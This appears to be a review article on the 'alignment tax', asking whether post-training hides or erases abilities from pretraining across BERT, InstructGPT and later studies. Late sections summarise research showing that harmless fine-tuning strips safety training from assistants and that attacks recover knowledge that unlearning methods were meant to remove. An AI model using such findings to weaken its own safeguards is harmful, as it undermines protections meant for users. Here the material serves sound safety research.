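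The last column helps separate lost facts from a changed output format. The question-answering models had become worse at filling in blanks of any kind, which may account for some of their missing facts. But that can't be the reason for the losses in the bottom two rows, because those models filled in blanks better than BERT did and still lost 24% and 42% of its facts. Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model has limited room for facts and drops some to make space for others.

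Some of these losses are probably less serious than they look, because an answer that slips from first place to second counts as forgotten. The gains suggest that such small moves were common. The researchers estimate that SQuAD's text covers only 0.5% of the statements about people's births and deaths, but the SQuAD 1.1 model gained right answers to roughly 3% of them, so it can't have learned most of those answers from SQuAD. More likely, answers just below first place moved up, and others presumably moved down in the same way.

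### InstructGPT with and without worked examples

InstructGPT's published results include scores with and without worked examples in the prompt, but no such analysis of the model's internals. A few examples can hardly teach a model a new skill, so if adding them eliminates a drop in scores after fine-tuning, the model still had the skill.

The table shows how far two 175-billion-parameter models fell below GPT-3 when all three were given the same kind of prompt. One is a model with only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the other is the PPO model trained without the pretraining term. Negative figures are improvements.

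| Test | SFT, zero-shot | SFT, few-shot | PPO, zero-shot | PPO, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 11.7 | −0.6 | 14.4 | 7.5 |
| SQuADv2 | 6.6 | 3.9 | 20.6 | 17.8 |
| QuAC | −2.7 | −3.4 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| French to English | 2.0 | 4.9 | 14.8 | 13.4 |

DROP is the clearest case of supervised fine-tuning hiding a skill without erasing it. Without examples in the prompt, fine-tuning lowered GPT-3's score from 27.5 to 15.8. With four worked passages in the prompt, the fine-tuned model scored 35.9 and GPT-3 scored 35.3, so the loss was gone. At six billion parameters, fine-tuning lowered the score by 6.7 points without examples and raised it by 0.9 with them.

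The likely cause is the form of the answers. DROP's score, F1, combines precision (the share of the model's words that are in the correct answer) with recall (the share of the correct answer's words that the model gives):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the correct answer is "25 to 44" and the model writes "People aged 25 to 44 were second". Recall is 1, but only three of the seven words match, so precision is 0.43 and F1 is 0.6, even though the answer is correct. Contractors often wrote whole sentences. When asked who announced Ruth Bader Ginsburg's death, one answered "The Supreme Court announced her death", while a benchmark's reference answer would be only the name. A model that imitates such answers will score badly on DROP unless the prompt shows it that answers should be short.

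For the PPO model, the four examples recovered only about half of the performance lost on DROP, so at least that half was hidden. The rest may have been erased, or the model's newly learned behavior may have been too strong for four examples to override.

PPO training may also have weakened the ability to learn from examples, a skill acquired in pretraining. The SFT results on French show a hint of this problem. Examples raised GPT-3's score by 1.0 point but lowered the SFT model's by 1.8, which more than doubled the SFT model's deficit relative to GPT-3. A few-shot test can therefore miss a surviving skill if the model's ability to learn from examples is damaged.

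The PPO model's losses on SQuADv2 and French are the best candidates for real erasure because giving the model examples hardly reduced them, but this doesn't prove that the skills were erased.

### Later recovery experiments

In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2023), Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan studied prompting as a way to recover lost abilities. Palit, Draye and colleagues cite that paper in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) for the finding that a different prompt can restore such abilities.

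In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues looked for the surviving ability inside the model. They pretrained a small transformer to count letters in a string, almost always the letter *a*, and then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had one more *b* than *a*, so the model could keep counting *a* and add 1. Given a string with four *a*'s and two *b*'s, a model that does this answers 5 instead of the correct 2.

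Jain and colleagues call the added step a "wrapper", a thin layer of new behavior over an old ability. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons was enough to make the model count *a* again. At a higher rate, fine-tuning could damage the old ability itself.

They also trained small models to write children's stories, some with plot twists, and then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. In one version, only 12% of the stories still had a twist after this fine-tuning. When the model was trained on twists again, the share rose to 56% after 30 updates and 69% after 300. A model that had never seen a twist in pretraining also started at 12%, but it reached only 31% after 30 updates and 44% after 300. This comparison makes the result convincing because it shows how fast a model learns twists when it has no hidden skill to recover.

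Both experiments used small models and narrow changes in behavior. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) found a similar result for methods designed to delete knowledge. After these methods were applied, an attack recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, found a way to retrain a model without showing it the answers it would be tested on. They pretrained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then taught it about 20,000 new people. Within 150 updates, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

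To test whether the model still had the old facts, they retrained it on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The retraining data contained none of the facts in the test, so a model that had lost them should have scored close to zero. The actual model scored nearly 100% after those 150 updates and 96% at the end of the new training, so almost all of the apparent forgetting was a loss of access to facts it still had.

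Zheng and colleagues traced the problem to the bottom layers, whereas the damage in the failed BERT runs was near the top. Freezing the bottom layers raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, and rehearsal with a fifth of the old data raised it to 77%. EWC, which penalizes changes to important weights, reached only 13% without hurting the new task. Rehearsal may therefore work partly by restoring a model's ability to use knowledge it still has. The pretraining data in PPO-ptx could work the same way, though nobody seems to have tested this.

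### Loss of access and slow erosion

Palit and colleagues found both kinds of forgetting in the same training run. When they trained a model only on new facts, recall of old ones sometimes collapsed, partly recovered without any old data, and then slowly declined.

Their explanation is that training on similar new facts shifts the model's internal state in the same way for every question. Suppose a model is asked for an old acquaintance's hometown and scores Boston at 6, Denver at 3 and Lyon at 2. It then learns about many new people, all from French cities, which adds 5 to the score of every French city. Lyon now scores highest, with 7, so the model gets the old question wrong. But Boston still leads Denver by 3, and subtracting the shift restores the right answer. Once the model knows each new fact individually, the shift is no longer useful and training can reverse it. Smaller changes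 specific to each fact keep building up and cause the lasting decline.

Palit and colleagues then tested this on OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model. Recall of old facts recovered when the new facts were about invented people, but never when they were about the makers of real products, perhaps because the type of product hints at the maker, so the shift stays useful. But when the researchers removed a single direction from the change in each weight matrix, the model could again recall most of the old facts. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

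A skill can therefore show a steady, lasting loss and still be mostly hidden rather than erased. Post-training also gives new answers a common tone and length, among other shared features, so it could plausibly cause this kind of shift. However, the experiments tested only factual recall, not translation or reading comprehension.

### Gains and losses item by item

An average score can also hide losses when gains offset them. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) therefore counts answers that change from right to wrong separately from those that change from wrong to right, and corrects for lucky guesses.

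*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) reports a similar count for Gemma 4 31B, without the correction. It covers 121,305 sentence pairs in 101 languages. One sentence in each pair is grammatical and the other has a single wrong form, such as "the points system act" instead of "acts". A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

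The base and post-trained models agreed on most pairs, both passing on 78.2% and both failing on 4.5%. Post-training turned 14.5% of the pairs from passes into failures and 2.9% from failures into passes. Pairs that a model can only guess at should change in both directions about equally often, so luck probably explains only a small part of the loss. Gemma 4 had the most extreme ratio of the six model families, with five losses for every gain. The ratio for Qwen 3.5 was 1.4 to 1.

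In post-training, the model mostly lost its weaker preferences for grammatical sentences over ungrammatical ones. The base model's median gap in log probability between the two sentences in a pair was 5.0 for lost pairs and 8.0 for kept ones. Even a gap of 5 means that the base model gave the grammatical sentence about 150 times the probability of the ungrammatical one. At the same gap, the odds of losing a pair were 2.3 to 4.3 times as high in the rarest languages as in the most common ones. Neither pattern can show whether the knowledge was erased, because a temporary shift and permanent damage would both reverse the weakest preferences first.

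Better prompting is a more direct test. The table shows Gemma 4's accuracy, with every language counted equally.

| Prompt | Base | Post-trained | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, sentences scored alone | 85.56% | 76.09% | 9.47 points |
| A line naming the language, in that language | 88.36% | 78.06% | 10.30 points |
| The same line in English | 88.13% | 79.77% | 8.36 points |
| A question asking which sentence is correct | 84.38% | 82.33% | 2.05 points |

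Naming the language helped both models about equally, so it recovered little of the loss. Asking directly nearly closed the gap, which suggests that Gemma 4 still had much of its knowledge of grammar. But Chen and Jumelet counted lost and gained pairs only for sentences scored alone, so we can't tell from their results whether the model recovered the same pairs it had lost. The test itself may also account for some of the original loss, because the post-trained model saw each sentence inside its chat format while the base model saw plain text.

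The recovery doesn't extend to the other five families. In the largest model of each, the post-trained version did worse when asked outright than when its probabilities were compared. Averaged over all six families, naming the language barely changed the loss, which was 3.4 points compared with 3.5.

### What would settle the question

If a model regains a skill through something that could not have taught it, the skill was hidden, not erased. Worked examples brought back the SFT model's skill on DROP, and retraining on different questions brought back knowledge of the biographies. Finding knowledge with a probe is weaker evidence, because the model may be unable to use everything a probe can read.

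Erasure is harder to establish, because a failed attempt at recovery may only mean that the method was wrong. The best evidence would be a model that relearns a skill no faster than a similar model that never had it. Testing InstructGPT's French this way would require pretraining another GPT-3 without French text. A test that needs less compute is to train GPT-3 and the PPO model on the same few hundred translations and compare them on other sentences. If the PPO model catches up quickly, most of the skill it lost was probably only hidden. InstructGPT's published results include no test of this kind.

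By the 1960s, psychologists already distinguished what a person has stored from what the person can recall. Palit and colleagues also point to work on small networks from the 1980s and 1990s in which training on unrelated material brought back forgotten associations. One example is Harvey and Stone's *Unicycling Helps Your French* (1996).

Researchers working on BERT made less use of the idea, although Wallat and colleagues checked for a changed output format. A fine-tuned classifier also has no instructions to reword, so changing the prompt was not an obvious test. Even so, a careful reader in 2021 could have concluded that a lower score after post-training need not mean lost knowledge, so the distinction counts as anticipated. The same reader would have had little idea how much of the tax came from hidden rather than erased knowledge. *BERTnesia* suggested that fine-tuning removes between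 a quarter and a half of a model's facts from every layer, while the biography experiment later found that almost all facts survived.

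## Whether larger models forget less

BERT-large has 336 million parameters, and the smallest InstructGPT model has 1.3 billion. If forgetting changes with size, results from BERT may be a poor guide to assistants. Two studies from late 2021 suggested that pretraining protects a network from forgetting and that larger pretrained networks forget less. If so, the alignment tax should shrink as models grow. Some of the first assistants followed this pattern, but InstructGPT mostly did not.

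### Five tasks and fifteen tasks

In *An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning*, Mehta, Patil and colleagues (2021) trained models on text classification tasks one after another. They measured forgetting as the drop from a task's best score to its score at the end of the sequence, averaged over the earlier tasks. One sequence had five datasets, including news stories and Yelp reviews, with about 115,000 training examples each.

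To isolate the effect of pretraining, they trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, both from its pretrained weights and from random ones. Both versions learned the tasks about equally well at first, but the pretrained one later lost 16.7 points and the randomly initialized one lost 36.7. Replaying a few old examples reduced the randomly initialized version's drop to 21.6 points, which was still more than the pretrained version lost without replay.

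They then compared pretrained models of different sizes and added a harder sequence of 15 tasks with roughly 8,000 to 14,000 examples each. The table shows the average score just after learning each task and the forgetting by the end.

| Model | Parameters | Five tasks: score when learned | Five tasks: forgetting | Fifteen tasks: score when learned | Fifteen tasks: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
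| DistilBERT | 66 million | 77.7 | 16.7 | 64.4 | 18.8 |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 78.4 | 13.6 | 70.8 | 19.2 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 79.0 | 9.5 | 75.1 | 21.0 |
| BERT-large | 336 million | 79.2 | 10.2 | 75.7 | 23.4 |

Mehta and colleagues conclude that larger models forget less on both the five-task and fifteen-task sequences. Their figures support this for the five tasks, but BERT-large forgot the most on the fifteen. The results vary by a few points with task order, so the small difference between DistilBERT and BERT-base is weak evidence about the effect of size.

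BERT-large also learned the fifteen tasks better, so its scores had further to fall. By the end, the three BERT models, from smallest to largest, had average scores of 47.0, 52.9 and 53.8. These were 27%, 25% and 29% lower than when they learned the tasks, so size made little difference to the share lost.

RoBERTa-base did better than BERT-large on both sequences, with little more than a third as many parameters. Mehta and colleagues attribute this to RoBERTa's more varied pretraining text. That would help assistants, whose base models are trained on far more varied text than BERT was.

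### Flat minima

Their explanation for the benefit of pretraining is that it leads to flat minima, regions where the loss on a task changes little as the weights move. For small movements, they use this approximate limit:

rise in loss on the old task ≤ ½ × λ × (distance the weights move)²

Here λ is the curvature of the old task's loss in its steepest direction. If the weights move a distance of 0.2 and λ is 50, the loss can rise by up to 1.0. If λ is 5, it can rise by at most 0.1. This is another reason distance alone was a poor guide to the alignment tax.

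To test the idea, the researchers measured how much the loss could rise within a small region around the trained weights. Pretraining reduced this "sharpness" by more than 90% in image networks, but by only 13% or 40% on the five text tasks, depending on the size of the region. Better evidence comes from a training method designed to find flat regions, which cut BERT-large's forgetting from 10.2 to 6.9 points on the five tasks and from 23.4 to 17.1 on the fifteen.

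Flatness may explain why pretraining helps, but the evidence that it explains any benefit from size is weaker. The sharpness figures for text come only from DistilBERT, so they can't show whether larger language models have flatter minima.

### Larger image networks

Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, found a much clearer effect of size, mainly in networks that classify images. They pretrained each network on about 14 million labeled images, then fine-tuned it to recognize airplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer, and after that five other kinds of object. While learning the second five, a transformer with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5% in accuracy on the first five, and one with 86.7 million lost less than 0.5%.

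Larger networks forgot less only if they had been pretrained. Networks that started from random weights forgot roughly the same amount at every size. Pretrained networks were also better at the first task, which might have explained their advantage, so the researchers stopped training them early to match the other networks' scores on that task. The pretrained networks still forgot far less.

The proposed explanation is that large pretrained networks represent different kinds of object more separately. A network turns each image into a vector, and the researchers measured how much the vectors for different kinds of object overlap, where 0 means they are at right angles. For one network, the average overlap between objects from the two tasks was 0.907 without pretraining and 0.466 with it. Among pretrained networks, larger ones had less overlap.

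Overlap matters because training on one image can change a layer's output for another image whose vector overlaps with the first. Suppose the output is the dot product of the layer's weights and the image's vector, and training on a dog with the vector (0, 1) adds (0, 0.5) to the weights. The output for a cat with the vector (1, 0) doesn't change, but the output for a cat with the vector (0.6, 0.8) changes by 0.4, which may be enough to cause a mistake. Ramasesh and colleagues call overlap a partial explanation because they observed that overlap and forgetting fall together but did not change overlap directly.

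They also ran a preliminary experiment on language models with 57 million to 8.6 billion parameters. They trained the models on IMDb reviews for 1,500 steps and then on Wikipedia for 10,000. The best combined performance on the two kinds of text improved with size. But larger models predict both kinds better to begin with, so this is weaker evidence than the image results that larger models forget less.

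### Forgetting the pretraining task

All these experiments measured how well a network remembered one fine-tuning task after learning another. The alignment tax is a loss of abilities from pretraining, and an appendix to the same paper describes a closer test. After fine-tuning their networks on either ordinary photographs or pictures of house numbers, Ramasesh and colleagues retested them on the roughly 26,000 categories from pretraining. The last two rows show ResNets, an older type of image network.

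| Network | Parameters | Accuracy after pretraining | After fine-tuning on photographs | After fine-tuning on house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest transformer | 5.7 million | 27.2% | 18.6% | 0.9% |
| Middle transformer | 19.6 million | 37.0% | 32.2% | 7.8% |
| Largest transformer | 86.7 million | 47.7% | 43.0% | 30.2% |
| Smallest ResNet | 14.0 million | 37.9% | 12.3% | 0.01% |
| Largest ResNet | 62.6 million | 44.6% | 20.8% | 0.3% |

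The largest transformer, which had barely forgotten the first five objects, lost more than a third of its pretraining accuracy when it learned house numbers. The smallest transformer lost 97%. The ResNets lost almost all of their pretraining accuracy at both sizes, and the largest lost more percentage points than the smallest because it started higher.

The main results alone would have led a reader to expect a small alignment tax for large models, but the appendix suggested more caution, especially when the new training differs a lot from pretraining.

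Ramasesh and colleagues submitted *Effect of scale on catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* on 29 September 2021, according to AI-SCHOLAR's *Effects Of Model And Prior Learning Scale On Catastrophic Forgetting*. They presented it at a conference in late April 2022, after the InstructGPT paper had appeared. Submissions to that conference were already online during review, and Ramasesh and colleagues cite the study by Mehta and colleagues as an anonymous submission. A careful reader could therefore have found both studies before the InstructGPT paper appeared.

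### The first assistants

Early results from Anthropic seemed to confirm the benefit of size. Askell and colleagues tested models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and the assistant prompt made only the smaller ones worse at programming. This was not forgetting, though, and the researchers suggest that the prompt confused the smaller models.

Their fine-tuned alternative to the prompt, context distillation, does change the weights. It minimizes this loss:

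distillation loss = KL(original model with prompt ‖ new model without prompt)

The small drop it caused on Lambada did not depend significantly on model size. Askell and colleagues also warned that stronger alignment methods might still reduce performance.

The RLHF study by Bai and colleagues is better evidence. RLHF made their small models worse on a wide range of tests, but not their 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models.

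Instruction tuning also helped only models above a certain size. Wei and colleagues repeated the FLAN experiment with models of 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. Instruction tuning improved the two largest models on task types left out of training, but made the three smaller ones worse. The FLAN team suggested that learning the training tasks might use up all of a small model's capacity, leaving it worse at new tasks. This resembles the explanation in *BERTnesia* that a model drops some facts to make room for others. The threshold lies between 8 billion and 68 billion parameters for this model family and data, and may well be different for others.

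### InstructGPT's losses by size

InstructGPT's published scores suggest the opposite for reinforcement learning. The table shows how far each model fell below the GPT-3 of the same size, so negative figures are improvements. SFT means supervised fine-tuning alone, and PPO means RLHF without the pretraining term.

| Test | Training | Zero-shot, 1.3B | Zero-shot, 6B | Zero-shot, 175B | Few-shot, 1.3B | Few-shot, 6B | Few-shot, 175B |
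|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | SFT | 15.1 | 12.1 | 6.6 | 12.2 | 8.4 | 3.9 |
| SQuADv2 | PPO | 6.6 | 11.2 | 20.6 | 10.8 | 10.0 | 17.8 |
| French to English | SFT | 5.1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 6.6 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| French to English | PPO | 10.8 | 9.8 | 14.8 | 9.7 | 5.5 | 13.4 |
| DROP | SFT | 4.4 | 6.7 | 11.7 | 1.6 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| DROP | PPO | 3.0 | 7.6 | 14.4 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 7.5 |

With PPO, the largest model lost the most on all three tests, with or without worked examples in the prompt. With supervised fine-tuning, the largest model usually lost less than the smallest. The exception was zero-shot DROP, probably because of the form of the answers. The older studies' prediction held up fairly well under supervised training, which is the method they had used.

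However, the PPO losses do not rise steadily with size. When the prompt contained worked examples, the six-billion-parameter model lost the least on every test in the table. There are only three sizes, so the apparent trend may mostly reflect something unusual about the largest model.

One possible explanation is the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues used the same six-billion-parameter reward model for every model size, because training one with 175 billion parameters was sometimes unstable and using it would have greatly increased the compute needed for PPO. The largest InstructGPT model was therefore trained with a reward model that had about 1/29 as many parameters. A more capable model may be better at finding answers that a weaker reward model overrates, and learning to give those answers could move it further from GPT-3's normal behavior. In early experiments, six-billion-parameter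 reward models produced equally strong PPO models, but the InstructGPT paper gives no benchmark scores for that comparison. The training settings also differed somewhat between model sizes.

Another possible explanation is that larger models had more to lose. This explains most of the pattern in translation, where the zero-shot loss was 35% of GPT-3's score at the smallest size, 28% at the middle size and 38% at the largest. On SQuADv2, though, the share lost also rose with size, from 13% to 19% to 32%. A higher starting score can explain a larger drop, but not why the largest PPO model ended up scoring lower than the smallest, at 43.7 compared with 45.4.

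Adding pretraining data removed most of this disadvantage. With PPO-ptx, the largest model lost 4.5 points on zero-shot SQuADv2 and the smallest lost 6.5.

These results conflict with those of Bai and colleagues, who found that larger model size helped under RLHF. The two teams used different data and reward models, and mostly different kinds of tests. Neither result isolates the effect of size.

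### More parameters and more pretraining

Later research on supervised training has also found cases where larger models forget more. In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (2023), Yun Luo and colleagues trained language models on a series of instruction tasks and tested their general knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. Among BLOOMZ models with about one to seven billion parameters, the larger ones generally forgot more. Luo and colleagues suggest that the larger models had more to lose, as BERT-large did on the fifteen tasks.

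More pretraining can have a similar drawback. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Jacob Springer and colleagues compared two versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about one billion parameters. One was pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After instruction tuning, the version with more pretraining scored over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. The researchers think long pretraining makes the weights more sensitive, so the same change does more damage.

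The 2021 studies implied the opposite. Mehta and colleagues found that pretraining leads to flatter minima, and Ramasesh and colleagues found no case where longer pretraining increased forgetting. Both findings can still be right, because the older studies compared pretrained networks with untrained ones, or earlier with later stages of a fairly short pretraining run. OLMo-1B was trained on more than 2,000 tokens per parameter, far beyond the range those studies covered. Pretraining may protect a model from forgetting at first but make it fragile if pretraining continues much longer.

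### Predicting human behavior

Post-training can also damage an ability that ordinary benchmarks do not measure. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predict what people do in psychology experiments. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants.

In one experiment, people press one key if a word exists in English and another if it doesn't. One participant correctly rejected "bunkpunk" but wrongly rejected "seaplane". For each response, the model assigns a probability to each key based on the transcript so far. Its score is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the key the person pressed, so lower is better. If a base model gives the "seaplane" mistake a probability of 20%, its score for that response is 1.6. If post-training reduces the probability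 to 5%, the score rises to 3.0, even though the post-trained model gives the correct answer a higher probability.

Post-trained models did worse than their base models in nearly every comparison, across three model families and a range of sizes. The table shows the average gap for instruction-tuned Qwen models. Cohen's d measures a difference in standard deviations, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small.

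| Qwen generation | Gap between base and instruction-tuned models (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

The base models got better at predicting people over the same period, so they had more of that ability to lose as the gap widened. Binz and colleagues describe the loss as a form of alignment tax. Post-training made the models' answers more predictable, but that doesn't fully explain the loss. Their most probable answers also matched people's choices less often, which wouldn't have happened if the models had only become more certain.

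The newer models in these results differ from older ones in more than size, because developers also changed the pretraining data and the post-training. Binz and colleagues suspect that the post-training changes are responsible. Their finding that reasoning tasks were among the worst affected fits this, because training for correct answers works directly against predicting human errors. The network trained on addition facts in 1989 lost an old skill that the new training left out, whereas post-training may actively penalize the old skill, and greater size is no obvious protection against that.

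Post-training does not always have this effect. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on some of the same psychology data, predicted people's behavior better than its base model did, even in experiments that were not in its training data (d = 0.28).

### Which losses shrink with size

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Suppose a small model's score falls from 40 to 30 and a large model's falls from 80 to 64. The large model lost more points (16 compared with 10) but a smaller share of its score (20% compared with 25%), and it is still far better at the task. A developer deciding which model to deploy mostly cares about the final score, but the loss matters to someone asking whether alignment wastes what pretraining achieved.

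Increasing model size most reliably reduces how much a pretrained network forgets one fine-tuning task while learning a similar one. Larger models also tend to have higher final scores, though InstructGPT's PPO models on SQuADv2 are an exception. The number of points lost on pretraining abilities does not change consistently with size. It shrank for FLAN and in Anthropic's RLHF study, but grew for BLOOMZ and for InstructGPT's PPO models. The gap in predicting people has grown across model generations, but nobody has separated the effect of size from that of newer training.

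*The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) notes that researchers have proved that extra parameters reduce forgetting in linear regression, but that no such theory exists for the neural networks used in practice. It also cites evidence that training for longer can cancel the benefit of size. Its own results suggest that the effect of size depends on how much a network changes its internal features while learning. If so, which of two models forgets less could depend on whether both are given a light fine-tune or a long RLHF run.

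The older research therefore gave good reason to expect that large pretrained models would avoid the near-total forgetting of early networks, and they did. But it did not justify expecting the alignment tax to disappear with size, because the main experiments tested whether a network remembered its last fine-tuning task, and an assistant also has to keep what it learned in pretraining.

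## Which behaviors survive later training

Developers use post-training to change a model's habits as well as its skills, so that it refuses dangerous requests, stays polite and admits doubt. A base model already has habits from pretraining, such as continuing an insulting passage in the same tone. Researchers who studied forgetting before 2022 mostly measured skills, but their results imply that habits from pretraining may survive a short post-training stage, and that the next round of training may overwrite whatever the model learned in that stage.

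### Training BERT on one dataset after another

Yogatama et al. (2019), in *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence*, trained a BERT-base model to answer questions from SQuAD, then trained it on either TriviaQA, another question-answering dataset, or MNLI, an inference task. Its SQuAD score fell quickly in both cases. MNLI has its own output layer, so training on it left SQuAD's output layer unchanged, and the damage must have been in the layers below. The researchers tried many learning rates, but no model that did well on the new task kept its SQuAD score.

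They published the drop only as curves, but an overlapping team at DeepMind gave figures in a follow-up, *Episodic Memory in Lifelong Language Learning* (de Masson d'Autume, Ruder and colleagues, 2019). They trained BERT-base on five classification datasets in turn, with 115,000 examples each. Average accuracy at the end was 18.4%, compared with 73.6% when they shuffled all the data together. In each of the four orders they tried, accuracy on the first dataset ended at 1.1% or lower. In three of the four, accuracy on the last dataset was within two points of a model trained on it alone.

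These near-zero scores probably exaggerate the loss. All five datasets shared one output layer with 33 labels, and a model recently trained only on product ratings stops predicting the label for sports news. The team's experiment with four question-answering datasets avoids this problem because the model always answers by marking a passage of text. The table shows the SQuAD scores from that experiment in different conditions.

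| Training | SQuAD score |
|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 86.1 |
| Three other datasets, then SQuAD | 85.5 |
| Two other datasets, then SQuAD, then QuAC | 45.6 |
| The same, with 1% replay of old examples | 53.9 |
| The same, plus brief practice on 32 random old examples before each test question | 71.1 |
| The same, but with 32 old examples similar to the question | 78.0 |

Training on QuAC's conversational questions nearly halved the score, but practice on a few random examples recovered much of the loss. Random examples rarely contain anything useful about the test passage, so the model must still have been able to find most of the answers. Much of the loss probably came from the model adopting QuAC's way of answering in place of its earlier one.

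What BERT had learned in pretraining was much harder to displace. The 85.5 in the second row came after training on about 216,000 examples from other datasets. When Yogatama and colleagues trained the same kind of network on SQuAD without pretraining, it scored only 14.9. If training on the three earlier datasets had erased what BERT learned in pretraining, its final score should have been much closer to 14.9.

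This evidence is limited to skills, and the final SQuAD training may have repaired some of the damage. *CALM* (2020) found that catastrophic forgetting also occurs in the pretraining of large language models, and tested replay and constraints as ways to close the gap between general and specialized tasks.

### InstructGPT's toxicity and bias

InstructGPT offers a test of whether pretraining habits survive later training. Ouyang and colleagues had their models complete 5,000 sentence openings, such as one about a team suspended for hazing, and scored the results with Perspective, an automatic toxicity detector. They deliberately included many toxic openings, which raised all the scores. The table shows average toxicity for the 175-billion-parameter models.

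| Instruction | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.228 | 0.234 |
| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.427 | 0.400 |

Without an instruction, the RLHF models were about as toxic as GPT-3, even the PPO model, which had no pretraining data mixed into its reinforcement learning. RLHF did change how the models responded to instructions. Asking GPT-3 to be respectful made no difference, while PPO-ptx became less toxic when asked to be respectful and much more toxic when asked to be offensive. Human raters also found InstructGPT less toxic than GPT-3 with the respectful instruction and about equally toxic without it.

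This is a weak test, because the training gave the model little reason to change its default tone. The team told contractors to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness when they judged training answers, and reversed the priority only for the final evaluation. The model did change a pretraining habit where the training rewarded doing so. The contractors' instructions encouraged them to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and on TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions, an automatic judge rated 28% of GPT-3's answers as true, compared with 71% for PPO-ptx and 76% for PPO.

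Rehearsal explains the bias results better than a habit that lasts by itself. On the sentence pairs of CrowS-Pairs, GPT-3's uncertainty score was 0.410 bits, and the score for PPO-ptx, which also trained on pretraining data, was 0.413. Ouyang and colleagues treat higher uncertainty as less bias. PPO without pretraining data scored lower than both.

The measure also doesn't show whether a model prefers the stereotyped sentence. The respectful instruction, which asked PPO-ptx to be unbiased, made it more biased by this measure, lowering its score to 0.243. The offensive instruction lowered the score to 0.205.

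### Feedback throughout pretraining

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) argued that if pretraining habits are hard to remove, it may be better to prevent them. They drew partly on forgetting research, citing Ramasesh and colleagues, among others, for the finding that large models resist forgetting their training data. They reasoned that this limits what fine-tuning can correct.

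"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" describes models with 124 million parameters trained on 3.3 billion tokens. Despite the title, the feedback came from automatic scorers, which looked for offensive language, personal details such as email addresses, or badly formatted Python code. The most consistent method was conditional training, which puts a marker before each sentence or line of code to label it as good or bad. The model still learns from the bad text, but users start their prompts with the "good" marker. This reduced the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. On most language tests, the model did about as well as one with ordinary pretraining.

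To test timing, the team gave other models ordinary pretraining first and added feedback only for the last half or the last tenth of the data. For personal details, measured as the number per character of generated text, the scores were:

- **Feedback throughout:** 0.0013
- **Feedback in the last half:** 0.0018
- **Feedback in the last tenth:** 0.0023

Even a tenth is a high estimate, because the instruction-tuning project that Korbak and colleagues use for comparison spent 0.2% to 1.6% of its training budget on that stage.

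The comparison can't separate the effect of earlier feedback from the effect of more feedback. A model that gets feedback throughout training gets ten times as much as one that gets it only in the last tenth, and the researchers conclude that the amount matters. A model given feedback in only the first half would have helped to separate the two effects. It would also have shown whether good behavior learned early survives ordinary training afterwards, which a developer would need to know before moving safety training into pretraining.

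### Safety after harmless fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune a finished assistant on their own data for an ordinary purpose, such as answering customers' questions. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues tested whether such training overwrites what post-training taught. They used public datasets, including Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers written by an OpenAI model, and Dolly, which employees of the data company Databricks wrote. To imitate a developer who takes no special precautions, they removed safety-related examples, which left about 50,000 examples in Alpaca and 14,624 in Dolly. Fine-tuning on this harmless data still removed part of the models' safety training.

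*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes a case in which training Llama-2-7B-Chat on grade-school math weakened its safety. It also cites evidence that harmless examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formatting tend to weaken safety most. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same problem in models that process sound.

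The BERT experiments had already shown that new data can displace an old behavior without opposing it. Training a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another ruined its ability to find answers in a passage, even though the two tasks don't conflict. A careful reader in 2021 could have expected an assistant to become less likely to refuse harmful requests after training on data that contained no refusals.

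### Replaying a little of the old data

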